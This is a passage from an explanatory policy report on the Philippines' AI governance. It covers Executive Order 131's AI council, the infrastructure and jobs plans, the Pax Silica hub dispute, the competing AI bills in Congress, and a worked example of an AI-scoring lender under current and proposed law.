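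Protecting households' electricity supply requires building power plants before the data centers open. Even then, households could pay more for electricity, because the Philippines now imports much of its gas and data centers could push up demand for it. The council could ask the energy department to publish the expected effect on bills before agencies approve a large site.

### What the readiness rankings measure

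Aguda argues that the country already ranks high on AI policy and mainly lacks infrastructure. A 2025 index of government AI readiness partly supports him. It ranked the Philippines fourth in ASEAN overall, third for policy capacity and fifth for public-sector adoption, Context.ph reported. At the September launch, DICT's Gemma Baysic cited a different benchmark that put the country second in the region. Strategies and rules raise a country's score in these rankings, and the Philippines has many of both.

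The OECD's 2025 Digital Government Index measures how well governments run their own digital work, for example whether agencies share data and systems and design services around the people who use them. The Philippines scored 0.28, against a regional average of 0.37. The index does not cover private AI companies or data centers, so a country could build 1.5 gigawatts of capacity for foreign cloud firms and hardly improve its score if its welfare offices still had poor records.

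*Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout* gives developing economies, including the Philippines, scores below 0.11 on the International Monetary Fund's AI preparedness index. The fund's overall score for the Philippines in 2023 was about 0.5 out of 1, so the lower figure is probably for one of the index's four components.

Moody's Analytics and Capital Economics, two research firms, study economic growth and do not score the government. According to *AI governance framework coming*, Moody's Analytics thinks weak domestic demand, sluggish investment and political uncertainty are holding back the Philippines' AI potential. It also counts the failure to attract AI investment among the reasons the economy slowed during the Middle East crisis. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand held up better, partly because the AI boom brought them investment.

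Capital Economics is more pessimistic. It sees little benefit for the Philippines from the current surge in AI spending and expects little from wider use of AI later. The weak outlook for wider use is more worrying for DICT, because new data centers would mainly help the country benefit from the spending surge. Small firms and government offices also need machine-readable records and staff who can use AI.

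### The research center and the investment incentives

DOST's National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation (NAICRI) is less than a year old. It belongs to a research program that began a year earlier and has produced most of the results so far. DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program* describes several prototypes that researchers hope to test outside the laboratory in the program's second year.

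The most practical tool is vBANT.AI, a traffic system developed with the Metropolitan Manila Development Authority. It is trained on Manila street footage to recognize jeepneys, tricycles and motorcycles. Existing sensors in the road often miss the smaller vehicles. The system could also send live counts to traffic signals. Another tool, iTANONG, lets users question government databases in English, Filipino or a mixture of the two. It can run on an agency's own computers, which would help the agency comply with the new data residency rules.

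These are useful projects of the kind Balisacan calls "small AI", but they are prototypes, not yet public services, and the traffic system has not shortened anyone's journey. The center's founders also gave it the goal of keeping AI work going after project funding ends, which is harder than inventing tools. "The challenge was never ambition," said Franz de Leon, who directs the institute behind the center. "It was continuity." It will not be clear whether NAICRI has solved this until the first grants run out.

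The Board of Investments, an agency of the trade department, offers tax incentives to attract companies. Its Strategic Investment Priority Plan lists the activities that can qualify. Under the 2026 plan, the board is promoting Mindanao, the large southern island, for AI-enabled industries, chip design and mineral processing, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Gov’t eyes Mindanao as hub for AI-enabled industries, mineral processing* (2026). The board cited registered connectivity projects by Converge, a broadband company. It is unclear how much AI investment the incentives have attracted.

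DICT's masterplan, however, puts the main AI infrastructure on Luzon and treats Davao, Mindanao's largest city, as a future site. The two plans are compatible, since a chip designer in Davao can use a data center in Clark. But an investor who hears both presentations may not know where the government will put its power lines and cables first, which the council could easily clarify.

### Training

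The masterplan aims to retrain 1.3 million outsourcing workers, which over eight years would be about 160,000 people a year. DOST's program trained just over 400 people in its first year, including researchers, government staff and people from small businesses. It was never meant to retrain call center workers, and it is now developing a national online course and a scheme to train trainers. Given the gap in scale, the masterplan leaves much of the retraining to employers and schools.

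Marcos approved a national AI upskilling roadmap in June 2025. In August 2026 he was pushing to expand AI and digital training and to bring companies and universities closer together, because graduates' skills often do not match the available jobs (Geducos, 2026, *PBBM pushes AI, digital upskilling for 'jobs of the future'*). The government has announced targets and programs, but it is unclear how many people have completed the training or found better work as a result. Enrollment alone would be a poor measure, because a worker can finish a two-hour course on writing prompts without learning anything an employer will pay for.

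### AI and outsourcing jobs

AI could affect Filipino workers soonest in outsourcing. Foreign companies hire Philippine firms to answer customers' calls, process insurance claims and keep accounts, and much of this work consists of handling text and speech. The industry employed more than 1.9 million people in 2025, according to *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* (Smith, 2026). The masterplan's figure of 1.3 million is about 600,000 lower, so DICT either used an old figure or left some workers out.

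Some of the best evidence on AI in call centers comes from about 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied them as their company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. In 2023 they reported that agents with the tool resolved about 14 percent more problems an hour. New and less skilled agents gained the most.

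Higher productivity can lead to more jobs or fewer. If 1,000 agents each handle 14 percent more customers, about 880 of them can do the same work. The employer could cut the other 120 jobs, or lower its prices and win enough new business to keep everyone. The study tested a tool that helped agents, but companies can now buy systems that handle a whole conversation, and a client that uses one may not need the agent.

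The outsourcing industry's size in 2025 shows that AI had not caused a collapse by then. But the best models have improved much since, and contracts often run for several years, so job losses could come late and many at a time. A hiring freeze would hurt new graduates before it showed up in total employment.

Smith points out that the International Labour Organization distinguishes between automating a task and replacing a job. Some workers keep their jobs but find them worse, and call center staff say AI tools have made their work more demanding. One likely reason is that when software takes the easy calls, agents spend the whole shift on angry customers and complicated problems. Labor organizers want protections for workers.

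DICT expects the masterplan to create more than 500,000 AI-related jobs, along with 175,000 from infrastructure projects, and to raise national output by 10 to 12 percent by 2033. Data centers cannot account for most of the 500,000, because even a large one usually needs only a few hundred permanent staff. Most of those jobs would have to come from companies that use AI to sell new services. It is also unclear whether DICT subtracted the jobs that AI would eliminate. If 500,000 call center agents lost their jobs and 500,000 other people found AI work, the plan could meet its target while total employment stayed the same.

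### The dispute over Pax Silica

The government also hopes for jobs from Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains among friendly countries for AI and other technologies, from minerals and energy to chips and advanced AI models. The Philippines joined in April 2026 as the 13th member, according to The Standard's *Philippines US to build industrial hub to strengthen supply chain security*. The Philippine and US governments announced a 1,620-hectare industrial hub in New Clark City, in Capas, Tarlac province.

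At a Senate hearing on 14 August, the hub was projected to bring about 200,000 direct jobs and $70 billion of investment over ten years, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. But Newsbytes.PH's *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation* (2026) reported that officials also told senators that foreign investors had not submitted a development plan and that consultations with affected communities were incomplete. Without a plan, nobody could know which factories would come or whether they would hire that many workers.

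Opposition grew before President Trump's visit to Manila in November. About 6,000 people joined demonstrations in the capital and police detained at least 245, according to Human Rights Watch figures cited in *Marcos: Pax Silica signing not part of Trump’s visit agenda* (Docot, 2026). Protesters feared that the hub would displace farmers and the Aeta, an Indigenous people, and strain the water supply. In *Environmentalists Stand with Workers, Farmers and Indigenous Peoples against Pax Silica* (2026), the Center for Environmental Concerns called on the government to respect Indigenous communities' right to free, prior and informed consent. Student groups worried that the project would pull the country further into the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

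Opponents also asked the government to publish any terms in the agreement on control of the territory, legal jurisdiction, exemptions from regulation, taxes and security, according to *‘Make Pax Silica deal public’* (Rosete, 2026). These terms also matter for AI governance. If the hub's tenants received exemptions, the council might find that some of the country's largest AI companies did not have to follow rules that applied everywhere else.

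The two presidents did not sign a Pax Silica agreement during the visit. On 20 November, at a briefing in Shenzhen, Marcos called the initiative "our best opportunity to be part of the global discussion on AI". He said Southeast Asian countries should help decide where AI goes instead of only buying it (Ayeng, 2026, *Marcos Defends Pax Silica Initiative Amid Protests Over Tarlac AI Hub*). He also said he was "a little bit perplexed" by the protests because there was no deal yet and no specific provisions to oppose (Silvestre, 2026, *Marcos Jr. questions Pax Silica protests as lawmaker calls for skills training*).

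That answers only some of the objections. The location and size of the hub had been public since April, so farmers in Capas could worry about losing land without knowing the tax terms. Marcos's account is also hard to reconcile with his own office's. Ayeng reported that on 4 November the Palace had said it was waiting for an American response to a proposed framework. The terms may not have been final, but the government seems to have had a proposal it could have published.

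Marcos also promised that the site would have no data centers. "It's an AI center," he said. Excluding them would limit demand for electricity and water in Capas, but chip factories can also use a lot of both. The masterplan's main corridor for data centers starts at nearby Clark, so the hub could still compete with data centers for power from the same grid.

Smith accepts two arguments for taking part: Chinese pressure in the South China Sea gives Manila reason to work closely with Washington, and processing minerals at home could earn more than exporting raw ore. He wants the government to say which firms will hire, who will pay for training and what Filipino suppliers will be able to do if an investor leaves. The hub's jobs may not go to the people who lose work to AI, because a call center agent in Manila cannot easily move to a chip plant in Tarlac. Manila congressman Rolando Valeriano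 has called for updated engineering courses and more technical training, but a new engineering student will take years to graduate.

The Palace has invited students to submit a position paper. They could write a much better one if they could read a draft of the agreement. Trade officials still hope to sign the framework by the end of December.

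## Whether Congress should pass an AI law

Members of Congress had been trying to regulate AI for more than three years when Marcos signed EO 131. Representative Robert Ace Barbers filed a bill to create an AI Development Authority in March 2023 and was still promoting it in October 2024, according to *Lawmaker seeks AI ‘super regulator’* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in June 2025. A year later, members of the new Congress had filed at least 50 AI bills and resolutions, by Tupaz and colleagues' count.

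### The main bills

Senate Bill 852 and several House bills would create a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence. MEXC's *What is the proposed Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) lists House Bills 13, 1920, 3195, 5158 and 6920 among these bills. House Bill 2827 would put the same council under DICT as one of four new institutions, according to Manila Bulletin's *Bicol solons back PBBM's call for AI regulatory framework* (2025).

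House Bill 13, which Representative Martin Romualdez and two colleagues filed in June 2025, shows what such a law could contain. Its council would be a panel of experts, including a machine learning specialist, an ethicist, a psychologist and a human rights advocate. The president would appoint them for three or four years, and they would elect their own chair. They would write a governance framework for AI and a code of ethics for developers.

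A separate Artificial Intelligence Board would enforce the law. The DICT secretary would chair it, and the other members would be the science and trade secretaries and the heads of the intellectual property office, the privacy commission and the National Intelligence Coordinating Agency. The board could issue subpoenas, inspect a company's premises, appoint auditors to examine its algorithms and impose fines. But the bill requires the board to act unanimously, so the head of the intelligence agency could block a fine that every other member supported.

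Under the bill, people who knowingly used AI in prohibited ways would face six months to six years in prison. Some bans, such as the one on autonomous weapons, are fairly specific, but another covers any AI system that causes "unnecessary, unjustifiable and indiscriminate moral or pecuniary damage", and a company would have trouble knowing in advance what that means. The bill had been pending since July 2025, according to Policy Observatory.

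House Bill 9582 would create an AI Development Authority attached to DOST. It would set stricter requirements for high-risk AI and ban certain practices, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The authority's name comes from the 2023 bill. Bernadette Barbers revived the idea in the present Congress with *House Bill No. 73*. *Brian Poe introduces innovative AI governance bill* describes another version, in which the authority would also write the national AI strategy.

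Senator Pia Cayetano prefers a commission, according to ABS-CBN's *Pia Cayetano files bill to regulate AI, create 'National AI Commission'*. NewsWatch Plus reports that the commission would also sit under DOST. Raymond Adrian Salceda's *House Bill No. 57* proposes a National AI Code that would allow moratoriums on emerging threats and fund safety research every year.

### The House's combined bill

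The House is merging these proposals into one act. Watchmen Daily Journal's *Solon pushes legislative plan to accelerate AI adoption* (2026) reported that a working group under Representative Javier Miguel Benitez was combining more than 20 measures in February 2026. The Manila Times (2026) reported that by the end of June, Benitez could present a single substitute bill that drew on 26 bills, three resolutions and a privilege speech. House Bill 9582 is part of the same process, so the House is unlikely to pass it separately.

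The combined bill, the Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act, would set up in phases a Philippine AI Commission under DICT. The commission could not use its powers until it met defined readiness requirements. The bill would also give AI users rights and ban AI-generated abuse imagery and the use of AI to manipulate votes. Benitez told business leaders that his team had compared foreign laws without copying them and written the draft to survive a constitutional challenge.

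*Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026) reports that more of the bill's provisions concern building AI than restricting it. They include money for researchers' computing and measures to spread AI in small businesses and schools. This emphasis fits Benitez's statement that wide adoption of AI could add as much as $92 billion to the country's output by 2030.

About 60 people from government, industry, universities and civil society attended the working group's second meeting on 13 July. Researchers from the University of the Philippines presented a poll from a forum they had held in May. Of those who voted, 82 percent wanted a law that states general principles and leaves the details to agencies, and 92 percent accepted prison as a penalty, according to UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* (2026).

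Forum participants disagreed about where to put the regulator. DICT got 39 percent of the vote, DOST 35 percent and the Office of the President 17 percent. The forum had 138 participants, so DICT led DOST by about six votes at most. Voters also split evenly, at 47 percent each, on whether the law should fully or only partly override city and provincial AI ordinances. The bill did not address that question.

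It is unclear whether the bill has advanced since July. A working group is an early stage. The committee still has to approve the text, the full House has to pass it, and the Senate has to agree on its own version. The present Congress and Marcos's term both end in June 2028, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. Many members will spend the first months of 2028 campaigning.

### How the proposed bodies compare with the council

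The council looks weaker in EO 131's wording than in some press accounts. TechPinas' *Philippines Establishes National AI Governance Framework* (2026) quotes Section 2, which makes the council responsible for "coordinating, facilitating, and monitoring" the framework's implementation. Europa Press's Spanish report used "supervising," a stronger term than "monitoring." The members come from the agencies for technology, science, education, labor, trade, finance and workforce training, and the president appoints one private-sector representative.

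| | The council under EO 131 | House Bill 13 | House Bill 9582 | The House's combined bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Body** | Inter-agency council | Expert council and a separate enforcement board | AI Development Authority | Philippine AI Commission |
| **Powers** | Coordinates, facilitates and monitors | Council writes rules; board investigates, inspects and issues subpoenas | Part of a risk-based system with stricter rules for high-risk AI | Regulates, once it meets readiness requirements |
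| **Independence** | Reports to the president | Experts have fixed terms; board members are agency heads | Attached to DOST | Under DICT |
| **Penalties** | None of its own for companies | Fines of unstated size, and up to six years in prison | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Budget** | Unclear | Whatever Congress gives it each year | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Permanence** | Until a president changes the order | Until Congress changes the law | Until Congress changes the law | Until Congress changes the law |

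None of these bodies would be very independent. A commission under DICT or an authority attached to DOST would have to regulate its parent department's AI projects. The Commission on Human Rights' *Position Paper on House Bills* recommends a single "mother bill" with an independent oversight body and assessments of how AI systems affect human rights.

A statute would not guarantee funding either. House Bill 13 leaves funding to the yearly budget law, so Congress could create the board and then give it almost no money. In the UP CIDS poll, 64 percent wanted to combine yearly funding with money set aside in the AI law itself.

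Some of the bills would also repeat work the government has already done. The council in House Bill 13 would write its own governance framework, although DEPDev has just finished one. The bill would also create a research center in addition to DOST's new center and the older one, which the trade department has since handed to the education department, as Tupaz and colleagues note. The bill would repeal executive orders that conflict with it, but two frameworks can overlap without conflicting, so Congress would need to say explicitly what happens to EO 131 and its council.

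### What a statute could add

The best reason to pass a law is that an executive order cannot by itself place new duties on private companies. EO 131 names six principles, including fairness and equity, and transparency and explainability, but a customer treated unfairly by a company's software cannot sue over these principles. Erika Fille Legara, who headed the education department's AI research center, made a similar point at a forum in June 2025. "Governance begins where principles leave off," she said (Philippine Institute for Development Studies, 2025). She wanted clear policies, named responsibilities and enforcement.

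A statute would also be harder to undo than an executive order. The president who takes office on 30 June 2028 could revoke EO 131 on the first day, as Donald Trump did with the American order that NEDA's staff had once used as a model.

Philippine orders often last much longer than that. The data policy that EO 119 replaced dated from 1964. The National Council on Disability Affairs grew out of a 1978 presidential decree, and later presidents reshaped it by executive order in 2008, 2011 and 2026, according to Malacañan Palace's *Executive Order No. 109*. The mining council has also outlasted two presidencies. A new president who wants to change AI policy may find it easier to keep the National Artificial Intelligence Council and replace its instructions.

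Neglect is a bigger danger than repeal. The next Executive Secretary might stop calling meetings, and few people outside the government would notice. House Bill 13 would require its council to report every year to the president and both chambers of Congress, so if the council did nothing for a year, an opposition senator could at least ask about the missing report. But a statute cannot make officials act promptly. The privacy commission, which was also created by statute, waited four years for its first commissioners.

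Mistakes in a statute also last longer. House Bill 13 defines AI as the simulation of human intelligence in machines "programmed to think like humans", which is an odd description of most software that ranks people or predicts what they will do. If this definition were in an executive order, Marcos could correct it within days, but once it is in a statute, Congress would have to pass an amendment.

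### The argument for capacity first

Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, writing as members of AI Safety Diliman's governance program, do not think the country necessarily needs one comprehensive law. They argue that it matters more whether agencies have studied the risks and have the technical staff and systems to enforce whatever rules exist. They warn against "kitchen sinking", or putting every available control into a single law, and against copying foreign laws.

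In June 2026 they considered coordination more urgent. They suggested that the government either choose an existing agency to lead or create an inter-agency body, and Marcos created such a body five months later. The order meets one of their main requests, but the risk studies and the staff are still to come.

Ferrer (2026), in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, is more critical and says that Congress is trying to regulate an AI economy the country does not have. There is evidence for this in *AI, Law, and Governance*, where Tupaz (2025) pointed out that the Philippines ranked 67th of 83 countries in the Global AI Index, last among the six largest ASEAN economies. He described the country as an importer, user and occasional deployer of AI that has little bargaining power with the foreign companies that develop it.

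This is a good argument against a law that mainly regulates developers. It is much weaker against one that regulates the banks, employers and hospitals that use AI on Filipinos, because those organizations are in the country, where regulators can reach them. *From principles to practice* (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026) addresses this problem of making rights work in a "downstream" country. It counts five rights in House Bills 2827 and 3195, the same number as in House Bill 13.

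Benitez's readiness requirements partly address the worry about capacity, since they would keep an unprepared commission from making decisions it does not understand. But a government that disliked the commission could keep it short of staff, and its powers might never take effect. Congress could avoid this by setting a deadline after which the powers take effect even if the requirements have not been met.

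Waiting until agencies have the capacity to enforce an AI law has a similar problem. An agency with no legal duty to audit AI will find it hard to justify hiring auditors, especially when the budget department can ask which law requires them. The agency's legal duties and staff probably have to grow together.

### A test: a lender that uses AI

Suppose a lending company in Manila makes small loans through a phone app and scores applicants with a model from a foreign supplier. A market vendor in Samar, one of the poorer islands, applies for 20,000 pesos, and the app refuses her in under a minute. Her own record is clean, but the model gives her a low score because borrowers from her town often repay late.

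#### What she can do now

EO 131 gives her no claim against the lender. The council could help indirectly by asking the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write rules on credit scoring. The SEC licenses lending companies and is attached to the finance department, which has a seat on the council.

The Data Privacy Act lets the loan applicant correct false information, but the lender's information about her is true. The act's rules also forbid decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing, unless the person consents. The lending app can ask every applicant to consent on its first screen, and the lender might also argue that refusing a loan has no legal effect. In its advisory on AI, the privacy commission expects companies to explain such decisions and let people contest them. This is more helpful to her, though a court may read the act more narrowly.

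Republic Act 11765, a 2022 law on financial consumer protection, may be her best chance. It gives customers, including prospective ones, a right to fair treatment and lets the SEC and the central bank examine the firms they supervise and punish violations. But it was not written with scoring models in mind, and the SEC would have to decide that judging a woman by her neighbors' debts is unfair. The central bank's voluntary AI principles do not cover her lender, which the SEC supervises.

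#### What House Bill 13 would change

House Bill 13 would improve her present position. The lender would have to tell her that it uses AI and explain the result in plain language, and she could contest the decision and have a person consider it.

She would have more trouble proving discrimination. The bill's list of protected characteristics includes ethnicity, sex, religion and disability, but not income or address. But it requires developers to guard against data that stands in for a protected characteristic, so she could argue that her town stood in for her ethnicity. The ban on social scoring would not apply, because the bill defines social scoring as rating people's influence from their followers, friends and posts.

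The enforcement board is also poorly suited to her case. The intelligence agency would have a seat, but the SEC and the central bank would not. The board could fine the lender, but the bill does not specify the amount or provide any compensation for her.

#### What the regulator would have to know

Someone would still have to find out whether the model is wrong about people like her. The lender knows how often its borrowers repay, but it has no repayment records for applicants it refused. If the model unfairly rejects good borrowers from Samar, the lender can't detect the mistake from its own data. A regulator could require it to approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and compare their repayment with that of other borrowers. That takes a statistician who understands lending, and the SEC would need to hire one under any of these bills.

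Another House proposal could complicate the job. It would require financial institutions to consider alternative data, such as digital transactions, when they assess borrowers, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House bill allows Pinoys to use digital transactions to prove creditworthiness* (2026). Two years of steady phone payments might help the vendor get her loan, but the same records would also give the model many more clues about where she lives and whom she pays.

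The best reform for this borrower would be a short amendment to the 2022 law. Congress could require lenders to give specific reasons for an automated refusal and offer a human review, and leave enforcement to the SEC and the central bank. This would require legislation, as supporters of a statute say, but not a new commission. A general AI law would do more good in the case of an AI tutoring company, because no existing regulator is clearly responsible for testing its product.

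### Vietnam and Japan

Vietnam chose the comprehensive approach with its Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect in March 2026. Like the European Union's AI Act, the law sorts systems by risk and gives both developers and deployers duties based on that risk. Vietnamese lenders that already used AI when the law took effect have until September 2027 to comply, so it is too early to know whether the law protects borrowers or mostly produces paperwork. Philippine lawmakers could learn a lot by watching what happens around that deadline.

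Japan's parliament passed a much lighter law in May 2025. An AI headquarters, led by the prime minister and made up of the whole Cabinet, prepares a national plan. The law calls for companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it sets no fines. Tupaz and colleagues cite it as an example of a law that focuses on promoting AI and stating basic principles.

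EO 131 already gives the Philippines something close to Japan's arrangement, but without a statute. A law like Japan's would keep the council going after 2028 but would not help the vendor in Samar. Japan can also rely on experienced regulators in fields such as finance and medicine, so a light AI law leaves fewer gaps there than it would in the Philippines.

### Separate laws for separate harms

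The House has moved faster on narrow bills. In 2026 it passed a child online safety bill with AI safeguards by 284 votes, according to GMA News' *House OKs child online safety bill with AI safeguards*. It also passed a bill against troll farms that covers misleading AI-generated media released without disclosure, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026).

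News of a Senate bill on AI-related layoffs broke in November, three days before Marcos signed EO 131. Senator Erwin Tulfo's bill would require employers to give six months' notice and retrain workers before dismissing them because of AI, and to give higher separation pay when a dismissal is justified, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Tulfo seeks six-month notice, reskilling before AI-related layoffs* (2026). The Labor Code already requires one month's notice and at least a month's pay for each year of service when a machine replaces a worker. House Bill 13 would set separation pay at the Labor Code's level, so a call center agent would gain more from Tulfo's bill.

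Narrow bills let lawmakers discuss one harm with the people who know it best, but they can also create problems of their own. Eco-Business' *Philippine anti-online disinformation bill feared to threaten freedom of speech* reports that critics fear the disinformation bill threatens free speech, and that media advocates would prefer a comprehensive framework for responsible AI. If Congress passes five such laws, each with its own definition of AI, it will write into law the overlap that the council is supposed to reduce. A short general law could supply common definitions and a basic right to explanation and review, and leave the rest to laws on lending, labor and elections.

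### Reactions to the order

Few people outside the government have publicly commented on EO 131. Most of the early coverage repeats the order's contents or Claire Castro's explanation at the Palace briefing. TechPinas's guide for ordinary readers describes the common direction for agencies as a way to reduce duplication.

House leaders have spoken about AI in more general terms. In February 2026, Speaker Faustino Dy III urged ASEAN's parliaments to pass laws on responsible AI (Lalu, 2026). Six days after EO 131 was signed, Senior Deputy Speaker Ferdinand Hernandez called for lawmakers in the region to work together on AI's dangers (Orcullo, 2026).

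Earlier statements suggest how some groups might judge the order. The president's business advisers wanted companies included in a national AI task force, and the private sector now has one seat on the council. Labor organizers wanted protection for workers whose jobs AI changes. The labor department has a seat, but its secretary does not represent unions. The Commission on Human Rights asked for independent oversight, which a council of the president's own officials cannot provide.

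Marcos has created the AI council that the House's think tank wanted as a stopgap, and Congress has about eighteen months left to pass a law.
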